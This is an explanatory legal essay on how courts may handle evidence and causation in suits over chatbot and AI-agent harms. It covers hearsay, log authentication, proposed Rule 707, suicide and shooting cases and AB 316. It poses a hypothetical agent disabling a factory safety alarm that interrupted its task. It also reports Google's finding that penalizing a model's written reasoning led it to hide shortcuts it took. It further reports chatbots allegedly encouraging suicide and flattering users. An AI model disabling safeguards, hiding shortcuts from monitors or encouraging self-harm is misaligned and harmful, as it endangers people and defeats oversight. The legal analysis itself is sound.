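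Newspaper investigations, outside safety tests and former employees' complaints are not the developer's own statements, and courts often exclude them unless their authors testify. The March 2026 order in *Musk v. Altman* that limited Stuart Russell's testimony also addressed several such documents.

One was a *Wall Street Journal* article from March 2025 about Altman's removal and return as OpenAI's chief executive. Musk's lawyers wanted to use deposition testimony in which Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, answered questions about passages from the article, but they did not plan to show the article itself to the jury. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California excluded the testimony because no trial witness had written the article. The judge considered reading hearsay aloud in a deposition a "backdoor" way to introduce it.

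The judge allowed similar questions about an article in *The Economist* because McCauley and another former director, Helen Toner, had written it. An author's earlier article is still an out-of-court statement even when she testifies, but the usual danger of such statements is much smaller because lawyers for both sides can ask her what she meant and how she knew.

Musk also offered social media posts from May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he had left. Rule 801(d)(2) did not cover the posts, because it applies only to statements employees make while they work for the company. Musk's lawyers said they were offering the posts to show that Musk had no reason to discover OpenAI's commercial turn earlier, not to prove that what the posts said was true. The judge excluded them because Musk had previously said that he concluded OpenAI had turned commercial, and hired lawyers,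 in 2023.

The same posts might be admissible in an injury suit. The first eight ChatGPT cases concern harm in or after April 2025, about eleven months after the executive published his reasons. If those reasons included a danger that later hurt someone, a plaintiff could offer the posts to show that OpenAI had been warned, but jurors would need other evidence that the warning was correct.

The judge excluded the attorneys general's documents partly for the same reason as the newspaper article. She found that two press releases were hearsay and that no exception applied. She also excluded California's agreement with OpenAI and Delaware's letter of non-objection, because nobody from either office would be there for cross-examination.

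Another of her rulings may matter more for AI safety. OpenAI wanted to tell jurors that the law firm WilmerHale had investigated Altman's dismissal. She let witnesses testify that the company had consulted lawyers, but not that it had relied on an independent investigation by a prominent firm. A developer could face the same objection if it wants to tell jurors that an outside laboratory tested its model and found it safe.

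Either side can usually solve the problem by calling the evaluator. There are other ways too. If a developer repeats an evaluator's findings in its system card and endorses them, a plaintiff can argue that it has adopted them as its own statement. An expert witness may also base an opinion on an outside report that others in the field would reasonably trust, though not merely repeat it, as Russell did with the extinction estimates. (Accident reports by government investigators have their own exception and their own limits.)

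A change to the federal rules should make former employees' earlier statements more useful as evidence. Suppose a researcher posts that her company ignored safety warnings, then testifies that it took them seriously. Under the old federal rule, lawyers could use the post to challenge her credibility, but jurors could not treat it as proof that the company ignored warnings unless she had made the statement under oath at a proceeding or deposition. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) described an amendment that makes the earlier inconsistent statements of every testifying witness admissible as proof. It was due to take effect on December 1, 2026, unless Congress intervened. California has long had a similar rule.

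### Showing that a log is genuine

To authenticate an item under Rule 901, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the item is what the party claims. In a case over a chatbot user's death, for example, his sister could testify that she found the conversation on his phone and that it mentions things only he knew. That would link the messages to him as well as to his account.

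Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate a machine-produced record with evidence that describes the process and shows that it "produces an accurate result". Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify this in writing instead of testifying in court. For example, an engineer at the developer could certify that an exported log matches the conversation stored on the developer's servers.

Fake chat logs are easy to make. The advisory committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for evidence allegedly fabricated with generative AI. The opponent would first need enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The draft covers text as well as video, so it would apply to a chat log allegedly faked with AI.

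The committee's reporter has proposed a list of warning signs for judges to consider, according to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026). One is that a party offers a copy without the original file, and a family with screenshots often has only a copy.

The committee has held the draft back because few courts have faced the problem. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, only 15 had seen someone challenge evidence as a deepfake. Brinsa points out that judges could not report fakes that nobody noticed.

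### Authentic output and proposed Rule 707

Authenticating a chat log shows that the chatbot produced the sentence "This medicine is useless", but not that the sentence is true. That limitation hardly matters in the family's suit, because the family says the sentence was wrong.

Reliability matters when a party wants jurors to believe the output. Suppose the family's lawyer gives the man's 9,000 messages to an AI program, which counts 412 instances of the chatbot encouraging his delusions. If a psychiatrist relied on that count, the judge would test her method under Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony. The lawyer might instead have a paralegal testify that she ran the program and printed the answer. The committee thinks it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies in that situation, and a certificate under Rule 902(13) would show only that the printout is genuine.

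The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the draft it published in August 2025, a party offering "machine-generated" evidence without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a witness. The draft exempted simple instruments such as thermometers.

In its May 2026 agenda, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) counted two hearings and more than 70 written comments on the proposed rule. Groups that usually disagree objected to it. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, called it overly broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The pro-business Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the text would probably encourage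 unreliable evidence. The worry is presumably that if the rule sets conditions for admitting AI evidence without an expert, lawyers will conclude that they don't need one.

Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association answered that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Commenters also disagreed about whether an expert should always have to explain the system or whether good validation tests could be enough.

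The committee rewrote the rule in response. The new version covers only "artificial intelligence", and the party offering the output must give its opponent fair notice. That party must also establish that the evidence:

1. will help the judge or jury;
2. is based on sufficient facts or data;
3. is the product of reliable principles and methods; and
4. reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

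Proving this would ordinarily take an expert, although a judge could accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances". According to an explanatory note, judges should ask whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances and whether independent evaluators had tested it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude that result, unless an expert can show that the system was trained properly and has a low error rate.

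The lawyer would need to show how often the program that counted 412 messages agrees with psychiatrists who read the same kind of conversation. The rule would not affect the chatbot's original replies, because the family does not offer them as correct opinions.

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided to consult technology experts first rather than seek another round of public comment. Its parent body, the Standing Committee, also declined to advance the rule at its June 3–4 meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

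The promised conference, held in Boston on October 15, produced no rule. At the opening panel, on deepfakes, OpenAI's policy counsel, Shira Anderson, said she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The article cited burdens on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and disagreement over how to define AI.

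The delay probably matters less for large injury suits than for criminal cases. Lawyers in the ChatGPT cases already expect to question experts, and Rule 702 applies whenever an expert relies on AI output. Rule 707 also would not bind California's state courts.

### A model's written reasoning

Many newer AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the developer may keep a record of it. Suppose an AI agent that manages a factory's software switches off an alarm, and a worker is hurt. The record contains the sentence "The alarm keeps interrupting the task, so I will disable it." If an employee had written that, a court could admit it under the hearsay exception for statements of motive, and jurors would assume that he knew why he was acting. A model's sentence needs no hearsay exception, but jurors have less reason to assume that it accurately describes why the model acted.

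The written reasoning can influence what the model does, because the model reads its own text as it works. But other calculations inside the model also influence its behavior and may not appear in the text at all.

Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that, during one training run, it accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model then openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

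Suppose a developer argues that its model took no shortcut because the model's reasoning doesn't mention one. This argument is weaker the more often the model leaves out shortcuts it took. Assume that the model never mentions a shortcut it didn't take, and that a juror starts out thinking a shortcut is as likely as not. If the model leaves out 10% of the shortcuts it takes, the likelihood ratio described in the previous section is 1 divided by 0.1, or 10, and the juror should now be 91% sure that there was no shortcut. If it leaves out 40%, the ratio is 2.5, and she should be only 71% sure.

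Those percentages are only illustrations, and the real figure may differ between models. Before relying on a model's written reasoning, a party should therefore have an expert test how often that reasoning matches the model's behavior. The opponent should ask whether the developer ever rewarded or penalized the model, even by accident, for what it wrote in its reasoning.

An explanation requested after the accident is even weaker evidence. If a lawyer asks the model why it switched off the alarm, the model generates a new answer, usually from the records the lawyer supplies. That answer may sound convincing even if it is false.

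The model's motive also matters less legally than an employee's would, because the injured worker has to prove that the developer was careless or the product was defective, and neither requires proof of motive. The sentence about the alarm would be more useful as evidence that the system had detected the alarm and that nothing in its design stopped it from switching the alarm off.

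## What counts as a cause when a person also made a choice

In most chatbot suits, a person read the software's reply, came to believe or decide something, and then hurt himself or someone else. The developer will argue that the person's decision, not the software, caused the harm. Courts have heard similar arguments from bars, landlords and psychiatric hospitals, and they do not accept that a person's choice always frees everyone who acted earlier from liability.

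The plaintiff must prove that the defendant's conduct contributed to the harm. A defendant that did contribute can still escape liability if a later act was so unexpected that it would be unfair to hold the defendant responsible. In California, the defendant has to prove this.

### But-for cause and substantial factor

A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. When a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, running the light is a but-for cause of the injury if the cyclist would otherwise have crossed safely.

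California juries apply a slightly different test. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a standard jury instruction, a substantial factor is anything a reasonable person would say contributed to the harm. A remote or trivial contribution does not count, but the factor need not be the only cause. The judge may make the but-for test explicit by adding that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

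The notes to the instruction quote rulings that even a very minor force counts as "substantial" if it actually caused harm. But the plaintiff must show that it probably caused the harm, and if the probabilities are evenly balanced, the judge must direct a verdict for the defendant.

California's courts dropped their older "proximate cause" instruction partly because it confused jurors. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a twelve-year-old boy had drowned in a lake, and the jury found the defendants negligent but decided that their negligence was not a "proximate cause" of his death. The state's Supreme Court disapproved the instruction because jurors might think that "proximate" meant nearest in time or place. The same mistake would defeat most chatbot suits, because the user's own act is nearly always nearest to the harm.

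The but-for test gives the wrong answer when two independent causes operate at once and either would have been enough. The usual example is two fires that merge and burn down a house. Neither fire is a but-for cause, yet the law treats both as causes, and the judge leaves the optional but-for sentence out of the jury instructions. If a developer argues that a user's depression would have killed him anyway, the user's family might respond that the depression and the chatbot were each enough to cause his death. This argument would rarely succeed, because a chatbot that worsens someone's depression is not acting independently of it.

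### From the developer's decision to the injury

In the California instruction, "conduct" means the wrongful part of what the defendant did. The notes give the example of a woman who is at the scene of an accident only because her alarm clock failed. The failure is part of the chain of events, but nobody is at fault for it.

For the same reason, a family must show that a man would probably be alive if OpenAI had designed ChatGPT properly, not just that he would be alive if ChatGPT had never existed. They therefore need to explain what a properly designed chatbot would have done differently. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a woman said that a defect in her car had worsened her ankle injuries in a crash. General Motors had evidence that the crash would have broken her ankles in any car. The California Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have told jurors specifically about that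 possibility, but it let the verdict in her favor stand.

The man with bipolar disorder stopped taking his medicine after talking to a chatbot and died in a car crash. His family has to connect four events: the developer's decision, the chatbot's reply, the man's own decision and the crash.

| Connection | What the family must prove | What the developer may answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's decision to chatbot's reply | A flaw in the training, testing or filters led the chatbot to encourage him to stop | A carefully designed chatbot would have given the same reply |
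| Chatbot's reply to man's decision | He read the reply, and it contributed to his decision | He had already made up his mind |
| Man's decision to crash | Stopping the medicine contributed to his mania, and the mania to the crash | He would have relapsed anyway, or another driver caused the crash |

The evidence for these connections comes from different places. An engineer may be able to explain the reply, the chat log may show how the man reacted to it, and a psychiatrist can testify about the mania. (How often a flaw produces such a reply is a statistical question, which the next section covers.)

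A chain of causes can be less likely than any single connection in it. Suppose a juror thinks that the first connection is 75% likely, that the second is 75% likely if the first holds, and that the third is 75% likely if both do. The probability that all three hold is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. She finds each connection more likely than not, but she should still doubt that the flaw caused the death. The notes to the instruction describe causation as "a matter of probability and common sense". A defense lawyer can make the same point without numbers by listing everything that had to go wrong.

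### When a later act ends the developer's responsibility

A superseding cause is a later act or event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a defendant that blames someone else's later misconduct must prove all of the following:

1. The other person acted after the defendant did.
2. A reasonable person would consider the act a highly unusual or extraordinary response to the situation.
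3. The defendant did not know, and had no reason to expect, that the other person would act wrongfully.
4. The act led to a different kind of harm from the kind that the defendant's conduct could reasonably have been expected to cause.

The defense therefore fails if the defendant should have foreseen either the act or the kind of harm, even if it did not foresee the details. A developer that knew its chatbot could deepen violent delusions could not avoid liability merely because it had not foreseen that a son would kill his mother.

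A crime can be foreseeable too. In *Campodonico v. State Auto Parks* (1970), a California appeals court warned against reading "extraordinary" to mean something an ordinary person would not do. Ordinary people rarely respond to anything by committing a serious crime, so on that reading nobody would be liable for failing to guard against one.

Foreseeability also matters when the judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care, so some cases end before a jury hears them. Two California rulings suggest how each side might argue this point. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered money to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had encouraged that kind of driving.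 In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using FaceTime on his iPhone crashed into a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. The family said Apple should have made the app lock itself in moving cars. An appeals court rejected the suit without a trial, partly because it found the link between the phone's design and the crash too remote.

A chatbot is closer to Apple's phone when it only answers a question and closer to the radio station when it urges a user on. The chat log may show which it did, though a long log could easily contain both.

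### Suicide

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause. They reasoned that a person who deliberately killed himself had made an independent choice, so anyone whose carelessness had made him miserable was not responsible for his death.

California's main exception comes from *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), in which a family said the defendants had driven a man to suicide with threats and public accusations. An appeals court held that a careless defendant is liable if it caused a mental condition that left the person unable to control the impulse to kill himself. If the person could have resisted the impulse, the suicide is a superseding cause. A defendant that meant to cause serious mental distress can be liable even if the person could have resisted.

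Hospitals and jails are another exception because they may have to keep people in their custody from harming themselves. In *Meier v. Ross General Hospital* (1968), a psychiatric patient who had already attempted suicide jumped from an open window. Preventing his suicide was part of the hospital's job, so the hospital could not call his death an independent choice.

Developers will probably argue that a chatbot is neither a hospital nor a therapist. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to prevent his death. Developers can also cite *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), in which an appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a nineteen-year-old who had shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records.

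Both cases differ from the chatbot suits. The pastors allegedly did too little to stop a suicide, while the families allege that ChatGPT encouraged one. Osbourne's songs were the same for every listener, and he knew nothing about the listener in his case, but a chatbot receives what the user types and responds to it.

The exception for uncontrollable impulses is hard to use when a log shows a teenager planning his death for weeks. The log is strong evidence that the chatbot received clear warnings of the danger, but it also makes his decision look deliberate. Families may do better to argue that suicide was the harm the chatbot's safeguards were supposed to prevent, because a company that trains its software to detect suicidal messages can hardly claim that a user's suicide was unforeseeable.

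### The dispute in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents say that he first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it about killing himself. According to their complaint, the chatbot discussed methods with him, discouraged him from opening up to his mother and offered to draft a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI had relaxed its rules before he died, so that the model would continue such conversations instead of refusing them. That allegation matters because it connects the chatbot's replies to a company decision.

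In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI said that a full reading of Adam's chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot about risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that went back several years before he used it.

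Both accounts of the chats could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and give dangerous replies in between. The parties would still disagree about what the referrals prove. OpenAI can argue that Adam already received the advice a safer chatbot would have given him, and that it did not save him. His parents can reply that a safer chatbot would have stopped discussing suicide with him, and that a hundred referrals show how often the system detected the danger.

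If Adam's earlier risk factors show that he would have died when he did even without ChatGPT's dangerous replies, those replies were not a but-for cause and his parents lose. But if the risk factors show only that he was unusually vulnerable, they do not excuse OpenAI, because a wrongdoer must take its victims as it finds them. For example, someone who carelessly pushes a man with brittle bones is liable for the fractures, even if a healthier man would only have been bruised.

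The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025) supports the parents. It instructs jurors in negligence cases that a defendant cannot avoid responsibility just because another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor in causing the harm. OpenAI therefore needs evidence that Adam's illness would have led to the same result by itself. California's hearsay exception for defendants in wrongful death suits allows what he typed about his past to be part of that evidence.

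### When a user attacks someone else

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to murder. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI and Ikner in a Florida federal court in May 2026. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed another federal suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, according to Sutton's *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (2026).

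Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT identified Ikner's guns from photographs and explained how to use them, and that he relied on this advice in the attack. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that, according to the suit, he also asked when the student union was busiest. Joshi also alleges that the conversations as a whole would have alerted any thinking person to an imminent attack, and that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to refer the conversations to a human.

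Each of these allegations needs its own proof of causation. By Joshi's account, the shotgun failed to fire and Ikner went back to his car for a handgun. So the advice about the shotgun was probably not a but-for cause of Chabba's death, unless it gave Ikner the confidence to begin. The answer about busy times would matter if Ikner would otherwise have arrived when Chabba was somewhere else. Joshi pleads that ChatGPT's defects were a "substantial factor", but Florida's standard jury instruction requires but-for causation as well.

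In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that the harm was not foreseeable and that it had no duty to warn, Law360 reported. In October, it asked for the dismissal of three suits over the shooting, arguing that a chatbot is not liable for criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Chabba's widow has opposed OpenAI's free speech defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No ruling on the motions had been reported by early December 2026.

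OpenAI has also said that the information was publicly available. That is a good answer to the claim that ChatGPT taught Ikner how to use a gun, because he could have learned the same thing from a manual or a video. It is a weaker answer to the claim that ChatGPT should have recognized a plan, because a printed manual, unlike a chatbot conversation, has no record of the reader's other questions.

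But the claim about recognizing a plan depends on a longer chain of events. Joshi would have to show that a better system would have flagged the conversations, that a reviewer would have read them and called the police in time, and that the police would have stopped him. She may prove that OpenAI should have done more but fail to prove that doing more would have helped.

The suits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have stronger evidence of foreseeability. Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people there in February 2026 and then herself. OpenAI has admitted that it had banned her account over concerning use of ChatGPT, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026), and she got around the ban by opening a second one. The victims and families say the company should have told the police. They do not have to prove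 that a better system would have noticed her, but they must still prove that a report would probably have prevented the attack. In its September motions, OpenAI argued that the suits belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, which does not depend on whether a report would have prevented the attack.

If a Florida jury finds OpenAI liable, the company may not be able to shift most of the damages onto the gunman. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a case about a shooting in a store's parking lot, the Florida Supreme Court did not let careless defendants reduce their share of the damages by blaming the shooter for part of the harm.

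### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

No jury has yet decided whether ChatGPT contributed to a user's suicide or violence, but a Los Angeles jury has decided a similar question about social media. The plaintiff, a twenty-year-old woman known in court documents as K.G.M. and at trial as Kaley, said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants.

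As Huamani and Ortutay reported in *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026), Kaley began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Her lawyers blamed features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. The judge told jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos Kaley had seen, because a federal law, Section 230, shields platforms from liability for what other people post. So the jurors had to separate the effect of the feed's design from the effect of its content.

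Meta blamed her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube argued that it was more like television than social media and that she had used it less as she grew older. According to its data, she had watched YouTube Shorts, its feed of short videos, for an average of about a minute a day since the feature began. That figure is little evidence of how she used YouTube as a child, because Shorts launched in 2020, when she was already a teenager. A low average over several years can also include a few months of heavy use.

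After roughly a month of evidence and argument, jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. On March 25, 2026, they found both companies liable by votes of 10 to 2. They awarded Kaley $6 million, half of it punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Both companies said they would appeal.

The plaintiff could win even if Meta's arguments about her home life and therapists were true, because she had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. Jurors could believe that her family troubles were another. The 70% and 30% shares divide legal responsibility between the two defendants and do not measure how much of her distress came from each app. In setting them, jurors may have considered how badly each company behaved as well as how much it contributed to her harm.

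The verdict reveals even less about other users. Suppose that an app seriously harms one teenager in a thousand and has no effect on the rest. A jury hearing that teenager's case should find that the app was a substantial factor in her harm. It should reach the same verdict if the app harms half of all teenagers, so the verdict doesn't show how common the harm is.

Huamani and Ortutay describe the case as a randomly selected "bellwether", a trial that may influence the outcome of thousands of similar suits. But the plaintiff was selected from people who had sued, who are more likely than other users to have been harmed. Each of the other plaintiffs must still prove what the apps did to them, and Meta can win the next trial if that plaintiff's history is different.

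The verdict is somewhat encouraging for the families suing OpenAI, because it shows that jurors will hold a technology company responsible for a young person's distress even when they hear about other causes. It is less helpful in cases of suicide or violence, because Kaley survived and did not attack anyone. The jurors therefore did not have to decide whether a later act of that kind had ended the companies' responsibility.

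### California's ban on blaming the AI

A developer might also try to blame the model. California's jury instruction on superseding causes has a blank for the third party's name, and a lawyer could ask the judge to fill in an AI agent. California passed AB 316 to prevent this. Under the section it added, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

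The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) acknowledged that there were no examples of a defendant succeeding with this defense. Its example of an attempt was a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger $812.02.

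The California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet worried that courts would read the bill as barring any evidence about what an AI system did. Senators amended it in September 2025 to clarify that defendants keep their other defenses. The final text lets them offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others (their share of the blame). A jury can still divide fault between a company and the person using its product, as one did in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

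In the earlier example, an AI agent switched off a factory alarm before a worker was hurt. The agent's developer cannot deny responsibility by arguing that the agent made its own decision. It can still argue that the worker would not have heard the alarm anyway, or that the factory's owner had ignored instructions to keep the agent away from safety equipment.

The law is less clear when a developer argues that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. The law permits evidence about foreseeability, but this argument closely resembles the forbidden defense of blaming the agent. A judge could admit the evidence to show whether the developer was careful, and tell jurors not to treat the agent as a separate wrongdoer. The argument may be weak anyway, because a defendant need foresee only the general kind of harm. A developer that knows its agents sometimes take dangerous shortcuts cannot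 easily excuse itself by saying that this particular shortcut was new.

The law took effect on January 1, 2026, after the harm in the first eight ChatGPT cases, and its text does not address earlier injuries. That may not matter much to the families in those cases, because in *Raine* OpenAI has blamed the user's earlier illness rather than the chatbot's autonomy.

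## How statistics and reruns can show causation

In suits over drugs and chemicals, American courts divide causation into two questions. General causation is whether a product can cause this kind of harm, and specific causation is whether it caused this plaintiff's harm. Chatbot suits will probably raise both, because people became depressed, manic and suicidal long before chatbots existed, and doctors cannot tell from any symptom that a chatbot caused it.

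A plaintiff may not need scientific studies when the mechanism is well understood or the harm closely follows its cause, as Green, Freedman and Gordis explain in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (2011), a chapter of a manual for judges. If a chatbot tells someone to mix bleach with ammonia and the fumes injure him, his lawyer doesn't need a survey of chatbot users. The family of the man with bipolar disorder has a harder case, because people with that illness often stop taking their medicine even when no software encourages them to.

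### From a relative risk to a probability

Epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, compare how often a harm occurs among people exposed to something with how often it occurs among similar people who were not. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the relative risk, or RR. An RR of 1 means the exposure makes no difference.

If the exposure really causes the extra cases, the RR also gives the share of exposed people's cases that would not have happened without it:

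probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

If 10 in every 10,000 people who didn't use a certain chatbot needed hospital treatment for mania each year, compared with 15 in every 10,000 similar people who did, the RR would be 1.5. Ten of the 15 cases would have happened anyway, so the chatbot would account for the other 5, or 33%. If 30 users in 10,000 needed treatment, the RR would be 3, and the chatbot would account for 20 of the 30 cases, or 67%. A juror who knew nothing else about a plaintiff should doubt that the chatbot caused his mania if the RR is 1.5, and should think it probably did if the RR is 3.

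The probability passes 50% when the RR passes 2, which is why courts speak of a doubled risk. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), families blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects. A federal appeals court applying California law held that their statistics had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. A California federal court repeated the reasoning in a 2004 breast implant case, quoted on the defense lawyer's blog Tortini. The court explained that at an RR of 2, the product accounts for as many cases as all other causes combined.

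Other courts are more flexible. In a 2002 case against a dry cleaner, which Green and colleagues cite, a New Jersey federal court treated an RR of 2 as only one factor for a judge to consider in deciding whether an expert's method was sound. By ruling out other causes, a plaintiff may be able to show that the chatbot is more likely to have caused his mania than the average user's. Suppose genes are responsible for half of the 10 cases of mania that would have happened anyway. A user whose tests rule out those genes belongs to a group of 10 remaining cases, and the chatbot caused 5 of them. His probability is 50% instead of 33%, so an RR slightly above 1.5 would be enough for him. But this method works only if doctors know a large share of the other causes, and they often cannot say why a particular person became psychotic.

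The step from a group to one person also depends on several assumptions, which Green and colleagues set out:

- The study measured a real effect, and not chance, bias or confounding. A confounder is something linked to both the exposure and the harm, such as loneliness, which may lead people both to chatbots and to depression.
- The plaintiff resembles the people in the study. A risk measured in people who chat for ten minutes a day does not apply to someone who chats all night.
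- The exposure causes new cases and does not merely bring forward cases that would have come later. If it does bring them forward, the formula understates how often the exposure played a part.
- The exposure does not combine with another cause. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 10 and asbestos by about 5, but both together multiply it by 50 or 60, so neither figure alone works for a smoker who handled asbestos.

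An average can also hide large differences between people. An RR of 1.5 could mean that an exposure multiplies the risk by 5 for a tenth of the population and by only 1.1 for everyone else. The probability of causation would then be 80% for a plaintiff in that tenth and 9% for any other plaintiff. A chatbot that is nearly harmless to most people but dangerous to those close to psychosis could produce this pattern, so a plaintiff's medical history may matter more than the average RR.

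### What studies of chatbot users have found

The largest of the recent surveys, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), found a weak link between AI use and depression among 20,847 adults surveyed in April and May 2025. About 10% used AI every day. Of these daily users, 32.0% had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. Daily users had 29% higher odds of such symptoms after adjustment for age, income and other differences.

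Odds ratios exaggerate relative risk when a condition is common. Dividing 32.0 by 25.9 gives a risk ratio of only 1.24, which corresponds to a 19% probability of causation even if AI caused the entire difference. AI may have caused none of it, because the survey questioned people only once, and Perlis and colleagues write that the results would look the same if depressed people turned to AI more often. They also could not rule out the effect of earlier psychiatric illness.

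Following people over time makes it easier to tell whether chatbot use or lower well-being came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and contacted them again about a year later. Continued use of chatbots for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users had less contact with other people. However, only 439 users answered the second survey. The researchers corrected statistically for the missing responses, but the correction cannot rule out that users whose lives were already getting worse turned to chatbots for comfort.

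In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets which treatment, so the groups should be alike in other ways. The trials so far do not show that chatbots generally make people ill. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (April 2026), people who used either a therapy chatbot or ChatGPT for three weeks became less depressed than people who used neither. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared an AI that tried to form a relationship with its users with one that avoided doing so. The relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points more during conversations, but this benefit shrank over time and their long-term well-being did not improve.

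*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial that OpenAI and MIT ran with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text or voice and to discuss a particular kind of topic. Heavier users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, but participants chose how much to chat, so this finding, like a survey result, can't by itself show that heavier use caused either outcome.

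Comparisons between two kinds of chatbot are useful to a plaintiff, who has to measure a defective design against a proper one. But an experiment with 981 people would probably miss a harm that affects one user in 10,000, and researchers cannot ethically give a chatbot that they think causes psychosis to people who are prone to it.

For rare harms, the best evidence comes from medical records. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (October 2026) reported a study of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center since December 2022. The researchers classified 28 people (0.013%) as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. The chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of those cases and had rarely set off new ones. For 61% of the 28, it was their first episode of psychosis.

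The true number could be higher. According to an earlier version of the study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the researchers searched the records for keywords such as "ChatGPT", so they would have missed patients whose doctors never asked about it. But John Torous, a psychiatrist who expected a wave of such patients at his Boston hospital, says in Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that it never came.

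Plaintiffs will probably point out that 24 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The timing is suggestive because OpenAI has admitted that one version of GPT-4o flattered users too much. But many more people were using chatbots by then, and press reports in 2025 gave doctors more reason to ask about chatbot use. The study also did not compare rates of psychosis among similar people who did and did not use chatbots, so it provides no RR. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review published two months earlier, concluded that reports of psychosis among chatbot users could suggest how chatbots might cause harm but could not establish that they did.

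### Why counts of users in crisis are not a rate of harm

OpenAI has published much larger numbers. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these were roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

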